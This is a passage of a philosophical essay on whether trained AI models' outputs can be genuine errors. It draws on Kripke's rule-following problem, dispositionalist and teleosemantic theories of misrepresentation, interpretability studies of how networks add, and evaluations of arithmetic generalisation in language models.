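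For Kripke, however, what counts as a breakdown depends on the program that the machine's designer intended it to embody, and nothing in the physical object determines it. A designer might even want to use melting wires or slipping gears, and then a machine that one person regards as broken would be working perfectly for another.

For example, an eight-bit memory cell can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a simple circuit adds 200 and 100 and stores the result in that cell, the cell will hold 44, because 300 − 256 = 44. A programmer who wants the total will call this an overflow error, while one who wants the remainder after division by 256 will call it correct. Both can use the same circuit, and inspecting its wiring won't show which of them is right. The manual may settle the question, but only by recording what people intended the circuit to do.

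Someone who isn't troubled by scepticism about the designers' own meanings can accept the argument about machines and still call many outputs errors. If the designers wanted totals, 44 is wrong. The standard is then external, as it was for the kitchen thermometer. A trained model complicates this, because nobody wrote its program. An engineer could treat the parameters themselves as the program, in which case a damaged memory chip might cause an error of functioning but "cat" for a dog would not be one. Or she could appeal to the targets that the developers chose, which express their intention that labels should name the animal. (Some theories try to do without anyone's intention and rely on a history of selection or learning.)

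### Dispositions in normal conditions

The philosopher Jared Warren gives perhaps the best developed dispositionalist reply to Kripke in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). He answers the problem of finitude by breaking long sums into short steps. A person who is disposed to add single digits, carry, and move one column to the left has a chain of dispositions that leads to an answer for any two numerals, even if she would die before finishing.

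This works only if the steps are right, so Warren has to deal with the problem of error too. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out the three conditions he uses:

- A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with her general cognitive functioning.
- A disposition is general if she shows it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant class.
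- An answer is stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts.

On Warren's account, a speaker means addition by "+" if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable over normal situations. If she forgets to carry in one step of a long sum, Warren counts this as a mistake, because in normal situations she is stably disposed to carry in that step. He defines none of the conditions in terms of meaning or correctness, so the account doesn't look circular.

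Critics reply that the circularity is hidden in the choice of normal conditions. A speaker also has dispositions when she is tired or drunk, and a dispositionalist has to explain why the ones she has when sober and rested should fix what she means. Answering that she gets sums right when she is sober would be circular. Warren appeals instead to the situations in which her cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. On this view, the presence of oxygen counts as normal even though it affects what she says. Berg has doubts about this answer but doesn't pursue them.

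Berg objects more strongly to the stability condition. Suppose someone repeatedly asks the woman for 68 + 57, and she always answers 125. Berg imagines a function that agrees with quus on prime-numbered attempts and with plus on the others. Her answers depart from this function on 25 of the first 100 attempts, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million. Because that proportion tends to zero, her answers are stable for the deviant function as well as for addition. Warren could exclude Berg's function by requiring that her answers never depart from the function she means. But then nobody who ever slipped could mean addition, and the conditions were meant to account for slips.

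The objection from systematic mistakes seems more serious. Berg describes a speaker who isn't clear how elms differ from beeches and calls both "elm", even in good light and with a clear head. By Warren's conditions she means "elm or beech", so she makes no mistake. Yet she may believe that "elm" picks out only one kind of tree and be grateful when someone corrects her. Warren admits that some errors may survive in normal situations. Berg then asks what makes them errors, since the dispositions that were supposed to set the standard also produced them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normal conditions would also have to exclude all of the infinitely many deviant functions that a speaker might mean, and it is hard to see how they could unless they included the condition that she means addition.

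Warren's account probably works best for a person's occasional slips, which are rare in a trained model. A classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same photograph the same label each time. If it labels small dogs on sofas "cat", it does so stably, and in conditions like those of its training. On Warren's test, its label "cat" would then apply correctly to both cats and small dogs on sofas. Its users would disagree, but their standard doesn't come from the classifier's dispositions.

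Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, thinks the debate has asked for too much. He finds it as implausible to require a disposition to give every sum as to require anyone who means "prime" to be able to tell whether any given number is prime. On his view, meaning plus more plausibly consists in a disposition to accept something obvious and definitional. One candidate is the inference that if one group has m members, another has n, and they share none, the two together have m + n. Båve works out such an account only for the word "and". If it could be extended to plus, a system might accept the definition and still get sums wrong, and its wrong sums would conflict with something it accepts. A language model can produce sentences that define addition, but whether they govern its sums is partly a question about how the model works.

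Lane's objection applies before any of these refinements. Every dispositional theory assumes that we can already tell when a speaker has met the same question again and given the same answer. But repeating a sign correctly, even in the series 2, 2, 2, is itself a case of going on in the same way. Turing made a similar point about hardware when he wrote that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps suddenly between definite states, because everything moves continuously, and that it is a convenient fiction that a light switch is always either on or off. So when engineers report that a computer printed the same digit twice, they have already decided which physical differences to ignore.

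### Looking inside a network

Kripke's sceptic allows any fact about the speaker as an answer, including facts about her brain. Researchers can examine every parameter of an artificial network, and they could use an idea of David Lewis's to decide what to look for. He held that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and that quadding is a less natural function because its definition needs an extra clause. If researchers found a mechanism that treats all numbers alike, with no separate branch from 57 upwards, they would seem to have evidence for plus.

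Neel Nanda and colleagues came close to this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained about 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest, but much later in training it began to get the others right.

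The researchers found that the network turns each number into angles around a circle, at a few different frequencies, and combines them using the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. It scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each frequency k. The terms all reach their maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, and only then. The network failed when the researchers removed the frequencies that this explanation relies on, but removing the others did not harm its performance.

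This finding rules out some quus-like hypotheses that the training data had left open. A table of memorised answers would have fitted the training pairs, but the final mechanism treats unseen pairs like the seen ones. The finding alone doesn't show which outputs are mistakes. For 68 + 57 the network outputs 12, because 125 − 113 = 12. It computes a real quus-like function, which agrees with plus only when the sum is below 113. Nobody calls 12 an error, because Nanda and colleagues trained the network to give remainders. If a shopkeeper used the same network to total bills, 12 would be wrong, even though the network would calculate it with the same cosines.

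In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute and followed which internal features influenced which others. One path roughly estimated the total, another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

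So the model stated one rule and reached its answer by another route. If it had output 85, the answer would have been wrong by the rule it stated, which looks like the conflict that Båve's proposal would need. But Lane holds that following a rule requires acting partly because of an awareness of the rule, not merely acting in a way that fits it. The carrying rule seems to have played no part in producing 95, and the model's explanation probably reproduces what people write about sums. This is evidence that the model was not following the rule it stated in this case. Models may still follow the rules they state in other cases, since a model that writes out its carries before it answers may use what it has written. People also sometimes report the school method after recalling an answer from memory.

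### Kripke's challenge as a test

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher proposed using the argument to evaluate language models. They compare a model's training data to the woman's past sums. Success on a finite set of new cases doesn't show that a model has acquired the rule, because the new cases only make a finite list of examples longer. They therefore test abstraction (replacing particular values with variables) and recursion (applying a procedure again to its own output), which they think general rules require. They expect a model that had a rule to keep applying it to larger inputs, or at least to get worse gradually.

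In one set of experiments, they trained language models on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a certain length, then tested the models on longer numbers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
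| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with added numerical signals | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with marked digit columns | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Marking the digit columns shows the model which digits line up, but not how to carry. Barman and colleagues regard the gain as a positive result and as support for their diagnosis, because the model's ability to extend the rule comes mostly from the added structure rather than the examples.

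They also used a simple probe to read the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B. After plain training, the probe could identify the last digit of each number being added with 87.0 and 98.1 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy for the last digit of the sum was 12.7 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Training with the numerical signals raised accuracy for the sum's last digit to 84.8 per cent, yet the model still got only 0.1 per cent of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training. The information was available inside the model, but the model had not learned a procedure that worked for longer numbers.

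In another experiment, the prompt gave the model the rule for addition. The model had to add the last digit of each number and any carry, put the last digit of the result in front of the digits already found, drop the last digit of each number and repeat. For 68 + 57, the first step gives 8 + 7 = 15, so the model should write 5 and carry 1. The second gives 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so it should write 2 in front of the 5 and carry 1, which makes 125. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 to none. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps, so a right answer was weak evidence that the model had applied the rule.

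To test abstraction, Barman and colleagues used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, then apply it to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when they solved the second problems directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formulas. With much larger numbers, the scores dropped to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems and applied it correctly in 181 of them with the original numbers, but in only 90 with the large ones.

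The authors interpret these results narrowly. They chose arithmetic, geometry and school problems because someone can specify the right answers independently, and they don't claim to have measured how rules generalise in language at large. The prompts for the word problems name the variables, so the models don't have to decide which details to ignore. Longer numbers test whether a model can represent a long numeral as well as whether it can add. None of the models they name is among the strongest of late 2026, and the authors accept that tools or closer supervision of the steps might extend the range.

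A falling score also doesn't always mean that a model lacks the rule. If a system carried out each call correctly 97.9 per cent of the time, it would get about 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and about 48 per cent of 35-digit sums. Qwen3-32B's 39 per cent is not far below that, so much of its decline could come from small slips adding up, as they would for a person working by hand. The same calculation predicts about 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which got none right. (The comparison is rough, since many correct sums contained faulty steps.) By the paper's criterion, then, Qwen may be applying the rule unreliably, while Llama seems to lose it altogether.

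No result of this kind could answer Kripke's sceptic, because the new tests are finite too. Evaluators must already have decided that the task was addition before they can call a result of 39 per cent a record of slips, or a result of zero a failure to follow the rule. Addition is the evaluators' own standard, which they are entitled to apply because they set the task and stated the rule in the prompt.

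Kripke's own solution also relies on other people. On his account, members of a community can accept that someone means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they correct her when her answers differ. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, who belongs to a continuing practice of correction, with a model under test, which faces a benchmark they describe as a frozen record of judgments. "Frozen" is a little strong, since people do correct benchmarks, as Epoch AI did, and may use a model's answers as evidence of a fault. But during an ordinary test, the model gets no feedback on its answers.

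## How a trained state can be false: theories of misrepresentation since 1981

Unlike an ordinary test, training consists almost entirely of feedback. Since about 1981, several philosophers have argued that a history of correction or selection can give a state inside an animal a meaning, so that the state can later be false. If they are right and their argument also applies to trained models, a complete causal history of a model might already contain a standard for the model's outputs. The five-step argument drawn from the contrast between norms and natural laws includes the assumption that it could not.

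The word "cat" on a screen is false of a dog because English speakers use it for cats, and we don't need a theory of misrepresentation to explain this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this kind of meaning derived, like that of a stop sign, which depends on a collective arrangement. Theories of misrepresentation concern underived meaning, which a pattern of firing neurons is supposed to have although nobody agreed to use it for anything. The counterpart in a classifier would be a pattern of activity inside the network that leads to the label. If that pattern meant cat without any such agreement, the classifier would have its own standard of correctness.

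### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Colleen's spots mean that she has measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it can't be false, because if Colleen doesn't have measles, her spots never meant measles in this sense. Anyone who wants to explain thoughts in terms of causes and effects has to show how natural meaning can give rise to the kind of meaning that can be false, like that of the sentence "Colleen has measles."

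The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called the simplest attempt the crude causal theory. According to *Covariance II*, a chapter on his work, it holds that a symbol in the mind expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Suppose horses regularly cause a certain state in a farmer, and so do cows on dark nights. On the crude theory, the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", so she is right when she meets a cow at midnight and goes into that state. She could never be wrong, because anything that regularly caused the state would become part of its meaning. Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. It resembles Kripke's difficulty about Smith, who always forgets to carry when adding.

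A theory has to exclude more causes than cows and foxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists others for a state that is supposed to mean dog. LSD might produce the state, and so might the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?". A dog produces the state through an image on the retina, so a theory also has to explain why the state means dog and not that image.

Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that what a state means depends only on what causes it under normal conditions. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years, provided the weather was normal. Fodor replied that even if only dogs cause a state in good light, this doesn't explain why the state should still mean "dog" in bad light. If foxes also cause it at dusk, it might mean "dog or fox" then.

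Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a less demanding view, on which a belief has a certain content precisely when the two are positively correlated. This view allows misrepresentation, because a positive correlation allows exceptions. Suppose a classifier sees 100 cats and 100 dogs, ten of them small dogs on sofas, and labels 90 of the cats and those ten dogs "cat". Cats make up half of the photographs but 90 per cent of the ones labelled "cat", so the correlation is positive and the ten dogs can count as exceptions. But "cat or small dog on a sofa" fits 55 per cent of all the photographs and every one labelled "cat", so that correlation is positive too, and with that content the ten labels would be correct. Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would produce a belief with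 the simpler content. Correlation therefore allows for false states, but which states are false still depends on some kind of history.

### Dretske and the end of learning

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarises the theory he had published as a book two years earlier. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is a cat only if the probability of its being a cat, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1, and would be lower without the signal. He gives reasons for not lowering the threshold to 0.9. If someone draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and six white ones, you don't know that it is red. Information would also be lost in transmission. If one event makes a second 0.91 probable and the second makes a third 0.91 probable, the first may make the third only about 0.83 probable, which is below the threshold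 that each link met. On Dretske's definition, if a classifier is right nine times in ten when it outputs "cat", its output doesn't carry the information that the animal is a cat, even in the nine cases where it is one.

Dretske holds that false information is not a kind of information, any more than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He explains false beliefs by the functions that information-carrying things acquire. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless map-maker puts the patch where there is only desert, it still means water, so the map is wrong.

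Nobody assigns functions to neurons, but Dretske thinks that neurons acquire them through learning. An adult shows a child birds and other things and tells her which are which, until a state in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. That type of state now has the function of carrying this information, even when a particular instance of it doesn't. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a state that developed to indicate birds, so she has a false belief. In 1986 Dretske spoke of functions that a state acquires when conditioning recruits it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

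The child may have learned to respond to something that goes with being a bird rather than to birds. Dretske discusses this problem for water. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who has learned to say "water" has responded to oxygen every time. He proposes testing her on rust or air, which also contain oxygen. If she doesn't call them water, she was responding to something else. This test relies on what she would do with samples outside her training, but an airplane is also outside her training for "bird." Dretske needs to explain why her refusal to call rust "water" is evidence of what she learned, while her readiness to call an airplane "bird" is not.

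Fodor's objections, as the encyclopedia's entry on causal theories reports them, concern the same point. He denied that learning has any principled end, since children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for years. He also asked what would have happened if the learner had met a fox just before the end. Suppose a pupil who has learned to recognise dogs finishes her training and immediately takes a fox for a dog. Had she seen the fox an hour earlier, during training, it would have caused the same state. We might then just as well conclude that she had learned "fox or dog" and that her thought about the fox is true. Replying that her teacher meant her to learn "dog" uses the teacher's meaning to explain the pupil's, which a theory of how meaning arises can't do.

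### The end of training

A classifier seems to fit Dretske's theory well. He describes a program that recognises the letter A by discarding its size, orientation and colour, and he holds that a computer that merely passed on everything it received would recognise nothing. A pet classifier that gives one label to thousands of very different photographs of cats discards differences in the same way, and it learned to do so through examples and correction.

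Engineers stop adjusting a classifier's parameters at a known time, which largely answers the objection that nobody knows when learning ends. The stopping point can still be somewhat arbitrary, though. Engineers may stop because the money has run out, and it would be strange if the size of a budget determined which of the classifier's later labels were false.

Fodor's fox example needs a fuller answer. Suppose the training photographs include no small dogs on sofas, and the finished classifier labels one "cat". It would have given the same label on the last day of training, but the photograph would then have come with the target "dog", and training would have corrected the label. Likewise, a teacher would presumably have corrected the pupil about the fox. The corrections that training would have made seem a better guide to content than the responses the learner would have given before being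 corrected.

That answer depends on the training target, which a person chose. This would defeat Fodor's project, because he wants to explain meaning without assuming any. It is less damaging here, since nobody doubts that the people who label photographs mean something by "dog". But the standard then comes at least partly from them, and a classifier whose states mean cat only because labellers meant cat is closer to a map, which gets its meaning from people, than to a child, whose thoughts have meaning of their own.

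Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 also creates a difficulty. If a few dogs still produce the "cat" pattern when training ends, the pattern never carried the information that an animal is a cat, so it can't have acquired the function of carrying it. Strictly applied, his definition would leave such a classifier without any content to get wrong. Dretske allows that a child may at first acquire only an approximation to our concept of water. He also sets aside possibilities that nobody has reason to consider, as when we trust a voltmeter although its spring could in principle turn to putty. But a small dog on a sofa is an ordinary input for a program that sorts pets, so it can hardly be set aside in the same way.

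Further training makes it unclear when learning ended. Suppose an animal shelter buys the classifier and trains it again, with "cat" as the target for every animal small enough for the cat room. Afterwards, "cat" is correct for a small dog by the new training, but no particular photograph marks when the pattern's meaning changed. And if a developer updates a model every night from its users' corrections, its learning period never ends, and Fodor's complaint applies to it as much as to a child.

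### Selection, and what was selected

Ruth Millikan's theory, from 1984 onwards, doesn't need a teacher, because natural selection can also give things functions. The encyclopedia's entry on causal theories gives the example of rabbits, some of which happen to develop neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so the rabbits leave more offspring, which inherit the neurons. After many generations, the neurons are there because they helped rabbits avoid dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the general point in terms of how a state supports a function under the normal conditions in which that function evolved, rather than what the state merely varies with. Freezing helped earlier rabbits because real dogs were near, so if a rabbit today freezes at a stuffed dog, its neurons' signal is false.

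Something can keep a function of this kind even when it cannot perform it. A man's pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to secrete any, because the function depends on what such glands did for his ancestors. This gives functions an advantage over Warren's stable dispositions. If the classifier's "cat" pattern has a function that derives from the past, the pattern fails whenever a small dog on a sofa produces it, however stably that happens.

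It is unclear, though, whether training counts as selection. Natural selection works through organisms that reproduce at different rates, whereas a training algorithm usually adjusts a single network. Justin Garson proposed in 2011 that keeping some things and losing others could be enough, even without copying, so strengthening some connections in a brain would count. Training fits this looser idea fairly well. Under Larry Wright's older formula, a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. This would also include training, but it includes too much. Wright conceded that, under his formula, a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current would be gripping it in order to conduct electricity. Similarly, suppose a language model writes a false sentence, people post it online, and developers train the next model on it. The error would persist because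 of what it does, but no one would say the model's function is to spread it.

The most troublesome objection to Millikan is that selection doesn't determine a single content. Rabbits that freeze at dogs also freeze at anything that looks like a dog, and this is enough to keep them alive. So the neurons might mean "dog" or "dog-look-alike", and if they mean "dog-look-alike", the stuffed dog doesn't make them false. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that freezing at real dogs explains the rabbits' success, since look-alikes don't eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar replied that the correct explanation would use something like "predator with such and such features", because it makes no difference to the rabbit that the predator is a dog. Fodor added that selection is unlikely to act on single representations, and that if it did, it would have to give us innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. Fodor's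 objection doesn't affect functions that come from training.

The same indeterminacy arises for the classifier. If all the cats in its training photographs are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors, responding to furniture lowers the loss exactly as much as responding to cats. Engineers can find out which one the network uses by showing it a cat in a field and a dog on a sofa. If it uses furniture, however, they have learned only its disposition. A follower of Millikan could still hold that the pattern means "cat", because the labellers looked at the animals, and furniture lowered the loss only because it appeared with cats. The counterpart to Agar's reply is that agreement with the recorded label lowered the loss, so perhaps the pattern means "animal that the labellers would call a cat".

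### The loss, the labels and the purpose

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a case in which these possibilities diverge. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1000, which is too low. The network began as a general program with nothing to do with credit. Its makers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted it until its outputs came close to those scores. With different training data, it might have estimated people's political affiliation instead.

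The loss alone can't determine what 550 means. A political version of the network could have the same loss formula, and each network would have the function of making a certain number small. Only the data distinguish them, so an explanation of what 550 means has to include the labels.

Suppose the assessors consistently gave low scores to people from one district, who in fact repaid their loans as reliably as anyone. Lucie lives there, and the program gives her 550, as an assessor would have. Her result is right as a prediction of the assessor's score but wrong as a measure of how likely she is to repay. A theory of selected functions seems to favour the first reading, because training set the parameters to agree with assessors, whether or not the applicants repaid. The bank's purpose favours the second, because the bank bought the program to estimate how likely applicants are to repay.

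People can resolve this by specifying what they want measured, as they do with thermometers. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and the encyclopedia's entry on causal theories notes that it could be used to measure either. If the bank specifies creditworthiness, Lucie's score is an error by the bank's standard, and the engineers have reason to replace the assessors' scores with records of repayment. That would make the labels fit the purpose, but it would not show that the network's scores had meant creditworthiness all along.

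Even so, calling every function that depends on labels external may be too simple. Shepherds bred dogs to herd for their own purposes, but the dogs' descendants herd because of that selection, and would keep the inherited traits even if every shepherd forgot why the dogs were bred. Likewise, agreement with certain labels shaped a trained network, and its makers can't change that history by giving the network a new use. Whether this makes the standard the network's own depends on whether we judge by where the standard came from or by whether it still needs anyone to uphold it.

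### True uses and the false ones that depend on them

Fodor tried to do without histories. In the theory that he developed from 1987, a state means dog if it meets these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states more formally:

- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- If anything else causes it, such as a fox, it does so only because dogs do, and dogs would still cause it if the other things did not.
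- This dependence holds at a single time and isn't a matter of which connection came first.

A fox at dusk makes us think of a dog because it looks like one. If dogs stopped producing this thought, foxes would stop too, but if we learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still produce it. So the thought means dog, and it is false when a fox causes it. The last condition is needed for cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food. Without that condition, their salivation at the bell would have to mean food.

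Fodor's theory has trouble explaining why foxes would cause the state only because dogs do. The state is a chemical event in a brain, and many things could cause it directly. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa give the example of microelectrodes, which would cause it whether or not dogs did. We tend to explain the dependence by saying that the person mistook the fox for a dog, but this assumes that the state already means dog. Fodor's conditions may therefore describe what a state with meaning is like without explaining how it gets that meaning.

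The problem is easy to see in a network, because engineers can change its connections. Suppose they stop cats from producing the "cat" pattern. If the network recognised cats and small dogs on sofas by the same feature, such as a rounded furry outline against a cushion, the dogs will stop producing the pattern too. But removing its response to the dogs would also remove its response to the cats, so neither response depends on the other in the one-sided way that Fodor requires. (The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, jadeite and nephrite, which people long could not tell apart.) If the network used separate features, engineers could remove either response and keep the other. They could also write the pattern's values into the network directly, as in Adams and Aizawa's example of electrodes in a brain.

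The network clearly does have one dependence, since small dogs on sofas produce "cat" only because photographs of cats labelled "cat" once shaped its parameters. But this is a dependence on the past, like the bell's, and Fodor excludes it. For a trained model, then, the history he wanted to avoid is the most promising basis for an account of error.

### The stop-sign detector

Some people would deny that a trained model's outputs have content. Cappelen and Dever call this the "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view and discuss it with a program called StopSignDetector, whose light blinks when it gets certain photographs. Its makers trained it on photographs with and without stop signs. On this view, the blinking is evidence of a stop sign, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't represent that there is one. The blinking therefore can't be false, and only someone who relies on it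 can be mistaken. Those who think that a trained model can be miscalibrated but not in error hold this view.

Cappelen and Dever ask why we should call the program a stop-sign detector in that case. We know only that the light responds to some structural property of photographs, which they call S. Most photographs in one pile have S, and most in the other lack it. S may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Two networks trained on the same piles, with some randomness in their training, can sort new photographs differently, and if they do, they must be responding to different properties. Cappelen and Dever think the training gives us little reason to expect S to occur with stop signs outside those piles.

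A driver would immediately recognise a stop sign with a few strips of coloured tape on it, but when the program is given a photograph of one, the light stays off. The panda that a network classified as a gibbon is a similar case. Someone who thinks the program's outputs have content will call this a misclassification. Cappelen and Dever point out that a defender of the evidence view can't use that word, because it presupposes that the output was about stop signs. On the evidence view, we have only learned more about what S is. The photograph lacks S and the light is off, so the program has detected S perfectly. A detector of S is never wrong, for the same reason that the farmer is never wrong if she means "horse or cow on a dark night".

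Cappelen and Dever probably underrate the evidence that engineers have. If a detector does well on thousands of photographs that were not used in its training, there is reason to expect S to go with stop signs in photographs of the same kind, though not in ones that somebody has tampered with, since every instrument is reliable only within some range. They say their argument is not conclusive, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to talk about calibration without talking about content. To compute how often the detector is right at a given confidence, one has to decide what it would be right about. The frequencies for stop signs differ from those for S, and someone who chooses stop signs has taken the blinking to be about them, at least for scoring. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a complete theory of why such outputs are evidence would come very close to a theory of content.

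They themselves think the content of an output depends on external factors, such as the system's causal history, so we will not find it by examining the computations inside the system. If they are right, discovering S would explain why the light stayed off but would not settle whether it should have.

### Language models and their histories

Swampman is an imaginary being physically identical to an ordinary person but with no evolutionary past. Classical versions of Millikan's theory notoriously imply that his states have no content, because nothing selected them and they therefore have no functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that a theory based solely on evolutionary history will also struggle to account for what language models represent, since they did not evolve either. It recommends the looser notion of function that Nicholas Shea proposed in 2018, which gives up many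 of the evolutionary commitments.

This inference depends on the assumption that language models represent things. Someone who accepts the result about Swampman could accept it for language models too. The objection also doesn't apply to many of the theories in question, because David Papineau and Dretske allowed functions that arise from learning, and Millikan allowed cultural selection. Swampman's counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's parameters exactly. It would produce the same answers, but on historical theories none of them could be false by a standard of its own, because it has no training history. A copy of the trained file is different because it inherits a history. Anyone who finds the conclusion about the random file absurd has a reason to reject historical theories altogether.

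Language models usually go through more than one kind of training, which matters if functions depend on the past. An emu's wings descend from wings that selection shaped for flight, but they no longer have that function. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tie a trait's function to recent selection. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and the paragraph about green cheese may serve that function well. If the later rewards for preferred or correct answers count for more, the same paragraph could be a failure.

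The rabbits' problem then comes back. Millikan and Neander could say that dogs, not look-alikes, ate the rabbits, but when people rate answers, one that merely looks correct to them earns the same reward as a correct one. A mathematics problem with a reliable checker is closer to the rabbits' case, since a wrong answer fails however convincing it looks. Function-based theories may therefore connect a model's states to truth determinately in arithmetic or programming, and much more vaguely in history or medicine. This would depend on how each model is trained, and on whether rewards of this kind shape particular internal states or only the model's general behaviour.

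*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the prior question of whether a model's states do anything more than encode the statistics of text. It proposes looking at cases where statistics and content would lead to different responses, since a system that works with content should then follow the content. The paper cites findings from 2024 that language models' responses to wording and word order reflect the statistics of text and not logical structure, although "A and B" is true in exactly the same cases as "B and A". It doesn't claim to prove that language models lack representations of content. On a theory of selected functions, a failed test wouldn't prove this either, because a state, like a damaged gland, can have a function that it often fails to perform. But anyone who claims that a state has such a function would need evidence from the training, and couldn't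 simply call every failure a malfunction.

### What functions require of anyone

If some theory of this kind works, and a pattern in the classifier means cat because of how it got there, then the label for the dog would be false by a standard set by the classifier's history. It would not follow that the classifier ought to have done anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, defenders of these theories may all agree that no "ought" follows from a statement about functions without further premises. When they call functions normative, they usually mean only that a thing with a function can malfunction. They want "supposed to" in this thin sense because they are trying to explain meaning by facts the natural sciences could accept.

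This concession affects the five-step argument because, if these theories are right, a causal history could make an output false without a standard added from outside. But the history consists only of facts about what once lowered a loss or kept rabbits alive. Anyone who counts that falsehood as a fault in the classifier is adding a standard to those facts.

Even the thin sense may not pick out anything real. Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025), in *On the nature of mistakes in nature*, consider a hungry frog that misses a fly because sunlight on the pond dazzles it. Philosophers often qualify claims about dispositions with "all else being equal", which is why a vase in bubble wrap still counts as fragile. With that qualification, we can say that the frog is disposed to catch flies and that the light kept the disposition from working. Once we include the angle of the light in our account, however,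 missing the fly is exactly what the frog was disposed to do. Only our description has failed, and we correct it as we would correct a causal law. The frog is then in the same position as the detector of S.

Austin and colleagues argue that an organism makes a mistake when it does something that reduces, or threatens to reduce, its ability to flourish, meaning to go on living as its kind lives. Electrons make no mistakes on this account, because nothing they do makes them better or worse at being electrons. Austin and colleagues conclude that failing to produce the expected result can't be what makes something a mistake. Their best example comes from the pharmacologist Peter Witt, who gave drugs to spiders and reported the results in 1954. A spider on marijuana always left out the outer part of its web, so anyone who knows about the drug will expect that web. They still count it as a mistake,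 because it catches insects poorly and the spider needs to eat. In a place with different insects or less wind, the same web might not be a mistake.

The account answers the doubt about the frog, but it doesn't explain falsehood. A rabbit that takes a fox for a dog and freezes may save its life. If its neurons mean dog, they have misrepresented the fox, even though the rabbit has made no mistake in the account's sense. The drugged spider has made such a mistake without necessarily representing anything falsely.

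On this account, a classifier with fixed parameters is much like the electron. Labeling the dog "cat" doesn't change it or make it less able to label the next photograph. During training a wrong label does affect the network, but usually by making its later labels better. A developer might delete a model that does badly, which looks more like harm. But to call the bad label a mistake for that reason, one would have to say what it is for a classifier to flourish, apart from being useful to the people who keep it. Austin and colleagues believe that "there are oughts in nature", but they find them in living things, which have a good that doesn't depend on what anyone wants from them.

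## Whether an incorrect output violates a norm: the debate since 1969

Suppose a classifier labels a dog "cat", and the label is false, whether because of how people use it or because of how training shaped the classifier. It is a further claim that the classifier did something it should not have done. A printed timetable, for example, can be false even though it does nothing. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have proposed several ways to derive the second claim from the first, but many of them establish an obligation for someone other than the classifier.

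### Clocks and children

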